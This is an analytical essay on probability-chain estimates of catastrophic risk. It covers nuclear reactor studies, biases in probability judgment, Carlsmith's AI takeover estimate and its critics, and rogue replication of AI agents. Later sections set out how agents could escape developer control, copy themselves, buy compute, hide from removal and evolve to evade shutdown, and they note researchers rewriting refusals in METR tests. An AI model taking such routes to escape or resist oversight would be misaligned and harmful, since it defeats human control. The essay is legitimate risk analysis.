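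It is better evidence against those who thought the estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. If that were true, the chance of at least one American core melt by now would be about 2%.

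Designs and regulations have changed since 1975, which makes it hard to infer today's risk from the accident record. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl. Visualizing Energy notes that many of the ten core melts it counts happened in the industry's early years, and that estimates from the early 2000s put the risk at one per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team had warned against applying their figure to reactors in the year 2000, because they expected safety to improve.

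Some of those improvements came from the study itself. It found that a valve problem was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the operators of the affected reactors had dealt with it. A good risk estimate can later look too high because people fix the problems it reveals. A low accident count since 1975 would not have shown that the original estimate was right.

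Sornette and colleagues found a larger discrepancy for expensive accidents. They compared curves from the era of WASH-1400 with 99 events that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000, and concluded that the curves understated the frequency of billion-dollar accidents about a hundredfold. They suggest that analysts missed cascades, in which each failure makes further damage more likely. Some of the gap may also come from different definitions of cost, because the recorded losses include lost production and plant damage, while WASH-1400 counted the cost of moving people, decontaminating land and keeping food and water safe.

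WASH-1400 may therefore have underestimated the risk of core melts by a factor of several, perhaps as much as ten if reactors of every type are counted. That is a serious error, but far smaller than multiplication like General Electric's can produce. Rasmussen's team had failure records for many components and at least tried to account for dependence between failures.

### Chains and scenarios judged whole

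Instead of estimating each step, one can ask experts for the overall probability, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1957. These estimates may also be unreliable, because experiments have found that people who judge a chain as a whole tend to overestimate its probability.

*On the subjective probability of compound events* (Maya Bar-Hillel, 1973) reports an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet won if a single draw from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another required seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble returned before the next draw. Most people preferred this bet to the single draw, although its chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷). A third bet required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the single draw to this bet, although it had a 52% chance of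 winning.

The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw and don't adjust it enough. They therefore overestimate the chain, where each draw has a 90% chance, and underestimate the set of alternatives, where each has a 10% chance. Bar-Hillel's participants could see what was in each bag, so they didn't have to deal with unknown or dependent probabilities. Multiplying would have corrected their mistake.

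In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how a plausible story can have a similar effect. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

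The second figure can't be right if the first is, because every case in which both things happen is also a case in which relations break down. The analysts' answers are an example of the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe, even though it requires more things to happen.

Critics of this research argue that many apparent errors are misunderstandings. In its best-known problem, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and 85% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Wording does affect the error rate. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks and age among men in a health survey, 65% of people made the error if asked what percentage of the men fitted each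 description, but only 25% did if asked how many of 100 men fitted each one. But a misunderstanding like the one about Linda is unlikely to explain the Istanbul result, because each analyst there saw only one of the two descriptions.

A detailed account of rogue replication can mislead in the same way. For example, a thief might steal a model's weights and sell them to a criminal gang, which loses control of the agents, and the agents might then pay for servers with ransom money. This sequence is less likely than agents somehow getting out of control, but it may feel more likely. Writing out the steps and asking for a probability at each one is a sensible precaution against this error.

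In *Judgmental decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate unfamiliar quantities, either directly or by estimating simpler quantities and multiplying them. Breaking the problem up helped when the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates less accurate on other problems. The extreme problems resemble estimates of rare catastrophes, except that a forecaster may underestimate the probability of every required step. Those errors would not cancel in the product, as they partly do when some guesses are too high and others too low, which is usual when people estimate several quantities.

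### Missing branches and extra branches

According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses in reactors, but their numbers were realistic only if there was enough data and the engineers were imaginative enough to think of the important ways things could go wrong. In the same year as the Lewis review, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how well people notice what a fault tree leaves out.

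*Fault trees* (1978) presented people with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a final branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged to each branch. People who saw the full tree put about 8% under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to about 47%, but the group put it at 14%. Car mechanics also failed to notice much of what was missing.

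An omission can make the estimate too low or too high, depending on what is missing. A sceptic who forgets a route, such as deliberate release, will estimate too low a risk without noticing the gap. A worried forecaster can just as easily leave out a required step and estimate too high a risk. If an account goes straight from escape to catastrophe, few readers will notice that it leaves out resources and survival.

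Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it as two smaller branches. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built a general account of this effect in *Support theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then

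s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. When someone unpacks A into a list of its parts, the parts usually have more support between them than the original description had, because each one reminds people of something they would otherwise have overlooked.

Suppose "an agent gets outside its developer's control" has a support of 2 and "no agent does" has a support of 8. The judged probability that an agent gets out is 2/10, or 20%. If a forecaster instead lists three ways of getting out, each with a support of 1.5, their total support is 4.5. The probability rises to 4.5/12.5, or 36%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Listing the defences that might stop the agent would increase the support for "no agent does" and lower the probability again.

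In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the shares of US deaths due to different causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average estimate of 58%. When heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were judged separately, the average estimates added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and others raised their total from 32% to 53%. The true shares were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so listing causes separately made the estimates more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones. A list can remind people of real possibilities they had forgotten, but a higher total doesn't by itself show that their estimates have become more accurate.

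Philip Tetlock reports the same finding among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he had them work through detailed scenarios for a country's future, they gave the various outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%, although only one could happen. This made their forecasts less accurate.

### Twenty routes at 2%

A long list of routes can distort an estimate more than these experiments suggest, because small errors accumulate. Suppose there are twenty independent ways that agents might get outside human control in a given year, each with a true probability of 0.1%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If a forecaster rates each route at 2% instead, that still sounds cautious, and few people have a feel for the difference between 0.1% and 2%. But the estimated chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about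 33%.

This is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster reaches a misleadingly large number by combining many routes, each rated a little too high. Yudkowsky's point about middling probabilities applies in the opposite direction, because people are also reluctant to give a possible route a probability as low as 0.1%. If the forecaster had only refused to go below 1% for any route, the answer would still have been 18%.

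Lewis and colleagues made the legitimate version of this argument about reactors, that when many rare events each have a small probability, the chance of at least one happening can be rather high. But it is hard to estimate the probabilities of twenty unlikely events without overestimating some of them.

Someone can also commit this fallacy without writing down any numbers. A person who says "there are so many ways this could happen" encourages listeners to imagine a sizeable probability for each way and add them up. A sceptic who says "so many things would have to go right" similarly encourages them to imagine a probability for each step and multiply. Both remarks may be true without showing how large the risk is.

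The direction of the error therefore depends on how the forecaster makes the estimate. Judging a vivid scenario as a whole makes it look too likely, which is a good reason to break it into steps. But rating each of many required steps a little too low makes the outcome look too unlikely, while rating each of many alternative routes a little too high makes it look too likely. An estimate of rogue replication usually includes both kinds of list, since each required step can happen by several routes, and the forecaster can't tell whether the errors cancel.

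The total is sometimes easier to check than its parts. Watching one route for ten years would reveal little about whether its yearly chance of success is 2% or 0.1%, since in either case probably nothing would happen. Watching all twenty routes would reveal more. If each had a 2% chance per year, the chance of ten years without any success would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. At 0.1% per route, it would be 82%.

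## Carlsmith's estimate of AI takeover and its reviewers

The best-documented chain estimate of an AI catastrophe is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He gave reasons for his numbers and described his doubts about the method, and Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to rate the steps in his chain.

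Carlsmith's chain does not require an AI to copy itself. Copying comes up only in a footnote, where he imagines an AI with so many backup copies that destroying them all would require something like shutting down the internet. He worries about what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand fairly accurately what power over people would let them do.

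| Premise (by 2070) | Given all earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
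| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough estimate. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

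Carlsmith tried to guard against Yudkowsky's objection by writing a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being built, 35% to alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) being hard, and 20% to the resulting systems causing a catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%. But the shorter chain requires less to be true, so its probability should be at least as high as the 5.1% from the longer one. The discrepancy is trivial, but it suggests that he was fitting the three numbers to a total he already had in mind. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, because he was used to thinking in six premises.

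### The reviewers' answers

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their figures. Ten of them rated each of the first five premises separately.

| Reviewer | APS systems | Incentives | Hard alignment | $1 trillion damage | Loss of power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
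| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
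| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The other two were Nate Soares, who answered above 77%, and an anonymous computer scientist, who answered below 0.001%. The median of all twelve is just under 3%, a little lower than Carlsmith's original figure. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is well above the 44% that his ratings imply. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and may have been correcting for it.

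The 2023 LessWrong post that called chain estimates systematically too low uses these reviews as its main example. Its author thinks critics make too much of omitted routes to takeover, since nearly any AI takeover would involve nearly all of Carlsmith's premises. The author sees a bigger fault, which is that forecasters underestimate how strongly the steps are correlated. As evidence, the author points out that reviewers who rated one premise high tended to rate the others high too.

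The author admits that so small a sample deserves almost no trust, and the pattern is fragile. The five premises form ten pairs. On the post's scale, which stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%, the ratings of the ten reviewers in the table are positively correlated for eight of those pairs. Without Thorstad, whose ratings on two premises are far lower than anyone else's, only six pairs are positively correlated, and unrelated ratings would give about five. The two pairs the post discusses remain correlated without him, at 0.68 for hard alignment and loss of power (where 1 is perfect) and 0.62 for incentives and trillion-dollar damage. But with nine people and ten pairs to choose from, correlations of that size could easily be luck.

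A much larger sample would show that people apply a general outlook to every premise, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had conditioned wrongly. Kokotajlo, who expects governments and companies to respond badly, puts the probability of loss of power at 95%. Aschenbrenner, who expects them to correct their mistakes fairly easily, puts it at 20%. Both may have imagined the earlier premises coming true as carefully as anyone could and still disagreed about what would happen next.

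The correlation does matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose the reader trusts all ten equally. Averaging their ratings for each of the first five premises, then multiplying the averages, gives 6.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's ratings first, then averaging the ten results, gives 10.9%. The second calculation is correct, for the same reason that the forecaster who considers a permissive and a resistant world has to multiply within each world before averaging.

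### When the other side keeps being right

According to the post, an even more important problem is that people usually write chain estimates because somebody disagrees with them, so each step that goes against them is also evidence for the other person's view as a whole. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should be wary of betting against Boeing, even if the reasons for that bet are unrelated to the first three.

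This relates to Yudkowsky's point about imagined surprises. A sceptic who has imagined being wrong about the first four premises can decide to trust the other side more, but still can't think as they do, and so will probably rely on the same reasons as before when rating the fifth.

The ten reviewers' estimates show how large the effect can be. If the first four premises came true, a reader who initially trusted all ten equally should give more weight to those who had expected this. Kokotajlo and Lifland's combined share of the reader's trust would rise from 20% to 58%. The reader's probability for loss of power would then be 74%, compared with 55% for the plain average of the ten ratings.

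How far to shift depends on how much the two sides disagreed about the step. Carlsmith put the probability of strong incentives at 80% and Kokotajlo put it at 90%, so their appearance would hardly favour either view. Kokotajlo gave a 75% probability that alignment would be hard and Thorstad gave 0.1%, so if it turned out to be hard, that would favour Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 750. The post also includes a theorem that idealised reasoners learn to trust a simple source if its statements keep being true, whatever the statements are about. The theorem concerns an endless series of statements, so it doesn't establish how much to trust someone after four.

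### Soares and the chain for survival

Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rated the three-premise version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he wrote that even this was probably too low. Like Yudkowsky, he blamed Carlsmith's low estimate on middling probabilities, and he suspected that the 5% came mostly from the number of steps. If each step is given about 50%, six steps multiply to about 1 in 64 and three steps to about 1 in 8, regardless of the question.

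The reviews give this only limited support. Their median isn't far from 1 in 64, but estimates using the same six premises ranged from 0.00002% to 65%. Carlsmith's total also did not rise when he halved the number of steps. Soares expected the six-step version to lower his answer, but he got 69% when he tried it.

Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from a disagreement about AI, the largest part of which concerns what happens once dangerous systems are in use. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone, so there won't be many medium-sized disasters to learn from. He also expects people to ignore any that do happen, as he thinks they ignored the lessons of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but said reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also worth considering.

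In his replies, Carlsmith also said he was thinking of revising the probability of his fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and humanity losing power might be more closely linked than he had assumed. Raising that one conditional probability from 40% to 80% would double his total to just over 10%, though he doesn't say that this is how he arrived at the revised estimate.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires every premise to hold. Carlsmith had written a "positive" version, in which humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one premise fails, and it put the chance of avoiding it at about 95%. Soares replied that this only restates the same estimate. Survival now has six alternative routes, and giving each a 50% chance would make survival 98% likely. He wanted Carlsmith to try a chain in which survival requires every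 step to go right. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give survival a 22.5% chance. Soares made these numbers up to show the form of the argument.

Soares (2022) made the case at more length a year after Carlsmith's report, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, at over 90% within our lifetimes. He argued that disaster would follow if people lacked any one of three things: a way of using AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that work well enough to carry out the plan.

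That is right only if survival needs every item. Carlsmith replied to the three-part example that it doesn't, since things might go well even if AGI came within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. If so, 22.5% is only a minimum for survival, just as 5% is only a minimum for catastrophe. Together the two chains leave more than 70% of the probability unassigned. Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up as much as half the risk, which would keep the total risk under about 10%. Soares thinks most of those scenarios end in catastrophe. The two chains can't settle this disagreement, because it is about cases that both leave out.

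They did agree that some arguments really are chains, and that multiplying is right for those. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that you'll win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument into as many steps as it actually has and making anything that links them a separate premise. When he looked for such a link in his own argument, he couldn't see why the timing of AI's arrival should affect how hard alignment is. His best candidate was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning that Yudkowsky would be more likely to be right about the later steps if his predictions about the early ones came true.

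### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The strongest sceptical chain is about whether the technology will arrive at all. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Its judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that these estimates were far too high. Ari Allyn-Feuer works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, has placed well in several forecasting competitions.

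| Step (by 2043) | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
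| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they say they neither left out alternative paths nor failed to condition each step on the earlier ones. Their steps make few assumptions about how AGI will work, and their conditional figures differ from their unconditional ones in both directions. A world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does. It would also be more likely to go to war or regulate AI heavily, because other countries and frightened workers would have more reason to act. Success at the early steps therefore makes some later steps less likely.

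The cost and chip steps in the middle of the chain may still share a cause, which is how much computing power an AGI needs. Nobody knows that amount, and the paper's range for it spans eight orders of magnitude. If an AGI needs little, it will be cheap to run and the world won't have to make many new chips. The worlds that pass the 16% cost step are therefore mostly worlds where the chip step is easier, and the chip step's 46% may not fully reflect that. But raising it to 90% brings the total only to 0.8%. Also raising the robot step to 90% and the fast-learning step to 80% brings it to 2.3%. Reaching 10% would then require raising the cost step from 16% to nearly 70%, and a critic would have to justify that with an argument about computer hardware, not just by naming the fallacy.

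Someone replying to the LessWrong post tried to refute the estimate more quickly. The commenter assumed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first probability, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next five, because conditioning on more events gets harder. The chance of getting through all six steps without an underestimate is then about 8%. This argument is itself a chain estimate with invented numbers, and it treats the errors as independent and ignores overestimates.

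A more serious limitation is that the estimate doesn't measure the risk of rogue replication. An agent that copies itself across stolen servers doesn't need robots or the ability to do most jobs for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that cost would hardly matter to an AI that needed to perform an exceptional, destructive task only once. Rogue replication would still be possible if most of their ten steps failed.

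### Thorstad's 0.1%

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Carlsmith's figures are much too high. His own ratings imply a risk of roughly 1 in 5 million. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the premises about alignment and power-seeking lack support. Both rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will want it. He objects that an agent may have a use for something without pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For Carlsmith's conclusion to follow, AI systems must want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower all of humanity to get it.

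Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, for example by valuing people drinking green tea slightly too much. But he thinks writers on AI risk infer catastrophic misalignment from this sort of flaw without enough evidence. Many of their examples involve very simple programs, such as one that was rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. He expects language models to understand their instructions better than these programs did. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it answered no.

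The refusal is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power, since it was a chatbot's answer about an imaginary situation. Thorstad also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to tell us. His point about the missing step is stronger. Carlsmith has since conceded that his report somewhat neglected the trade-offs an AI would face in deciding whether to seek power when it could still lose.

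But the lack of proof for a premise doesn't justify giving it a probability of 0.1%. Thorstad's 0.1% for hard alignment and 0.5% for loss of power account for nearly all of his difference from Carlsmith. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's estimate of the risk about 32,000-fold, to 0.7%. The 0.5% is also hard to defend as a conditional probability. It applies to a world where alignment has turned out to be hard, which he thought had a 0.1% chance, and where AI systems seeking power have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who had been that wrong about how AI systems behave should be much less sure what those systems would do next.

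A little doubt about Thorstad's whole view would matter more than any of the individual ratings. A reader who is 99% sure that Thorstad is right, and gives the other 1% to Carlsmith's original estimate, should put the risk at about 0.05%. That is more than two thousand times Thorstad's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1%.

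## METR's 2023 definition and the dispute over which steps are required

The five-step chain for rogue replication begins with the abilities that METR named autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). METR defined them in 2023, when it tested how close language models were to having them. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called an AI system capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

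- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

Kinniment and colleagues left escaping from the developer's systems off the list because somebody might steal or leak the weights, and then even a model that is very bad at escaping would be outside those systems. Whoever has the weights can also retrain the model, which may bring out abilities that its developer never saw. A developer therefore can't rely on a model failing to escape to limit the harm it could do.

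To look for early signs of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), METR built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each of them twelve tasks. These ranged from searching a computer's files for a password, one of the easiest, to getting a Harvard student's login details with a fake email, one of the hardest. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails. When a model refused, a person rewrote the refusal as a promise to make a plan, because the researchers were testing ability, not willingness.

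The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name and tailored its message to that person. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of ARA, though they wouldn't rule it out for the next generation of models. The models they tested are now long out of date.

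METR had chosen tasks that it thought were easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that failed them almost certainly couldn't replicate, but one that passed them all might still be unable to. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later applied the same reasoning to its own tests of single steps.

Some of the later steps in the chain can't be tested this way. The 2023 post *Autonomous replication and adaptation* points out that a laboratory can't directly show whether a system would evade attempts to shut it down or could build up billions of dollars. ARA therefore describes what an agent can do, and leaves open whether it would escape, survive or do much harm.

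The definition overlaps with one later step, acquiring resources. An agent that meets the definition can earn money and turn it into computing power, so the capability step already includes most of the skill needed to acquire resources. A forecaster who gives capability 30% because earning money is hard for an AI, and then gives acquiring resources 30% for the same reason, has counted one obstacle twice. The later step should cover only the obstacles that an agent with those skills would still face, such as identity checks or a shortage of chips.

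### Routes out of control

How a model gets outside human control affects how hard the later steps are. The entries in this table are reasoned guesses, because no agent is known to have completed the chain by any route.

| Route | Easier afterwards | Harder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies out its own weights | Survival, because an agent that can beat a developer's security can probably hide | Resources, because it starts with no money or machines while its developer is looking for it |
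| A thief takes the weights | Resources, because the thief has machines and can remove the model's safety training | Becoming rogue at all, because the thief wants to stay in control |
| Somebody leaks the weights | Survival, because nobody can recall every copy | Resources, because a large model needs expensive hardware |
| The developer publishes the weights | Survival, because anyone can download the model again | Catastrophe, because defenders can study and use the same model |
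| A person launches an agent on purpose | Resources and catastrophe, because the person can supply money and a destructive goal | Survival, if police can trace the person and the payments |
| The agent copies only its instructions and memory | Resources, because a cheap server is enough | Survival, because the company that runs the model can cut it off |

An agent must be good at hacking to copy out its own weights, but a model can be stolen or published without having that skill. A forecaster who adds such routes to the chain therefore raises the estimated chance that some agent escapes human control, but may also have to lower the estimated chance that a typical escaped agent survives, because weaker agents can escape by the easier routes. The probability of survival has to be an average over the routes, weighted by how likely each is to have happened.

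*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, combines several routes to rogue replication. The first rogue agents appear in mid-2026, after developers publish the weights of capable models, and there are about 100,000 copies by November. In early 2027 China steals a better model, which leaks to others. Its copies replace most of the earlier agents and bring the population to about a million. Of the first wave, 70% are trying to make money and only 3% have destructive goals. By early October 2026 nobody had reported a population like this, so the scenario already looks too fast, although it was never a forecast.

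### Copying the instructions without the weights

*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) describes a route to replication that doesn't require model weights. It concerns agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work on long tasks and keep notes between them. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, hold an agent's instructions and personality and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. A large model's weights take up around a terabyte, millions of times more.

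To replicate, an agent of this kind gets access to a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files across and starts the program. Like the original, the copy then sends requests to a model that a company runs. In the post's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud host, the agent uses her login while she sleeps, and by morning two agents are running. The case would be worrying if she had stopped paying attention or the agent had moved to a server that nobody was supervising.

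A new copy can start on free hosting, or with a credit card the owner has given it. Later it would probably have to earn money. People have tried to get agents to fund themselves through prediction markets, odd jobs and new cryptocurrencies, and many of these attempts have failed.

Hosting companies, payment services and people who find security holes in the software could all help to stop such agents. The company that runs the model has the most direct control because it can refuse the agent's requests, so an agent that depends on a commercial model isn't strictly a rogue replicator. But the company has to recognise the agent among its ordinary customers. An agent that loses access can also switch to another company or to a model with public weights, which may leave nobody able to switch it off.

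The post compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money but don't threaten civilisation. Viruses can also be very hard to get rid of. In 2021 police in eight countries seized servers and arrested people to stop the Emotet malware, but within a year it was spreading again. The post expects this sort of replication to arrive sooner than replication with weights and to do less damage, since a model able to steal its own weights would probably be capable of much else. So a forecaster who raises the chance of escape because copying text files is easy shouldn't keep a probability of catastrophe that assumed a much stronger agent.

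### Could rogue agents pay their way?

In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* started a long debate about what would happen after an AI escaped. Segerie argued that people working on AI safety were neglecting the threat and that governments needed a treaty to stop such systems from spreading. He thought the main financial question was whether an agent could keep earning more than its computing costs, which he assumed were $1 an hour.

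A small difference in earnings matters a great deal if the agents spend everything on more copies. Suppose each week's income pays for the next week's computing. After a year, 1,000 copies would become about 142,000 if the agents earned $1.10 for every dollar they spent, but would shrink to about four if they earned 90 cents. The growth couldn't continue forever, since the agents would run out of customers or victims, and Segerie expected the numbers to level off.

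Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy. If the agents earned $1.10 per dollar spent, defenders would have to remove a little over 9% of the copies each week. If the agents earned $1.50, defenders would have to remove a third. Acquiring resources and surviving removal are therefore closely connected, and it makes little sense to estimate how likely agents are to survive without considering how much they earn.

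One commenter doubted that rogue agents could earn a surplus for long, because companies would run similar agents legally and competition between them would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of computing. A rogue agent would have to sell its work at the same low price while also paying to stay hidden. This is a good argument against agents that earn money legitimately, but it is weaker against agents that steal money or computing time, because they don't have to compete on price.

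Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and the main critic of Segerie's post, thought it would be hard to stop rogue agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from buying computing power. Hjalmar Wijk, one of Kinniment's co-authors, disagreed because many powerful chips are scattered around the world and nobody tracks them. Agents could recruit people to buy chips in shops, set up fake AI companies, or rent space in data centres that ask few questions. Another participant had rented three servers the week before, with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, without any identity check.

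Three servers might not be enough for a very large model. Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part, guessed that the weights of a future model might need 8 to 12. Wijk roughly estimated that a ten-terabyte model split across 20 such servers, with an ordinary data-centre connection between them, would probably run using perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the chips' capacity. The models best able to earn money may therefore also be the hardest to find enough servers for, so a very capable agent is less certain to complete the resource step than its skills alone would suggest.

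### Could a determined world remove them?

Segerie thought that removing the agents completely would be practically impossible. People would already be sharing the weights over file-sharing networks, and an agent could lie dormant on private computers until the search was over. Even shutting down the internet might not work, since one surviving copy would be enough to start again, and the shutdown would stop food from reaching cities.

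Ngo replied that the agents would be discovered, because an operation using millions of dollars' worth of computing would be a large criminal organisation, and the authorities have many ways to detect those. Wijk imagined dozens or hundreds of separate groups of agents, each with its own security, so that finding one wouldn't expose the others. He pointed out that governments have found it very difficult to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely.

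Ngo and Wijk disagree less than they seem to. Ngo was mostly talking about a large and growing population, while Wijk claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to wipe out. Wijk accepted that the world could keep these agents from getting most of the chip supply, and he said he was not claiming that they could take over or do significant damage. A thousand copies hiding in rented offices would count as survival, but they might be far too few to cause a catastrophe. A forecaster who puts survival at 90% while picturing Wijk's small groups, then estimates the chance of catastrophe while picturing a million copies, has left out the step of growing from a thousand copies to a million.

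People would also have to decide to track down the agents. One commenter estimated about a 60% chance that humanity would respond very cautiously, including by tracking down all autonomous AIs. Segerie was more doubtful, because most AI development would still look beneficial and strict rules would hurt useful systems too.

### From a surviving population to a catastrophe

Kinniment and colleagues worried about what thousands or millions of copies of an AI agent could do in several years. The copies could train better successors, learn to design biological weapons, commit ordinary crimes such as blackmail and ransomware attacks on an enormous scale, or pay people to commit crimes for them. No single copy would have to be brilliant, but the routes to mass death require some copies to become much more capable than they were when they escaped.

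Segerie argued from natural selection, which he and Grey also predict in their textbook. He thought it might favour copies that play dead when someone looks for them. Over time, he expected it to make the population more capable and more inclined to protect itself, until the agents competed with people for energy and space. He put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60% if agents can adapt fully, hide successfully and resist shutdown. He did not expect the first agents capable of ARA to kill everyone.

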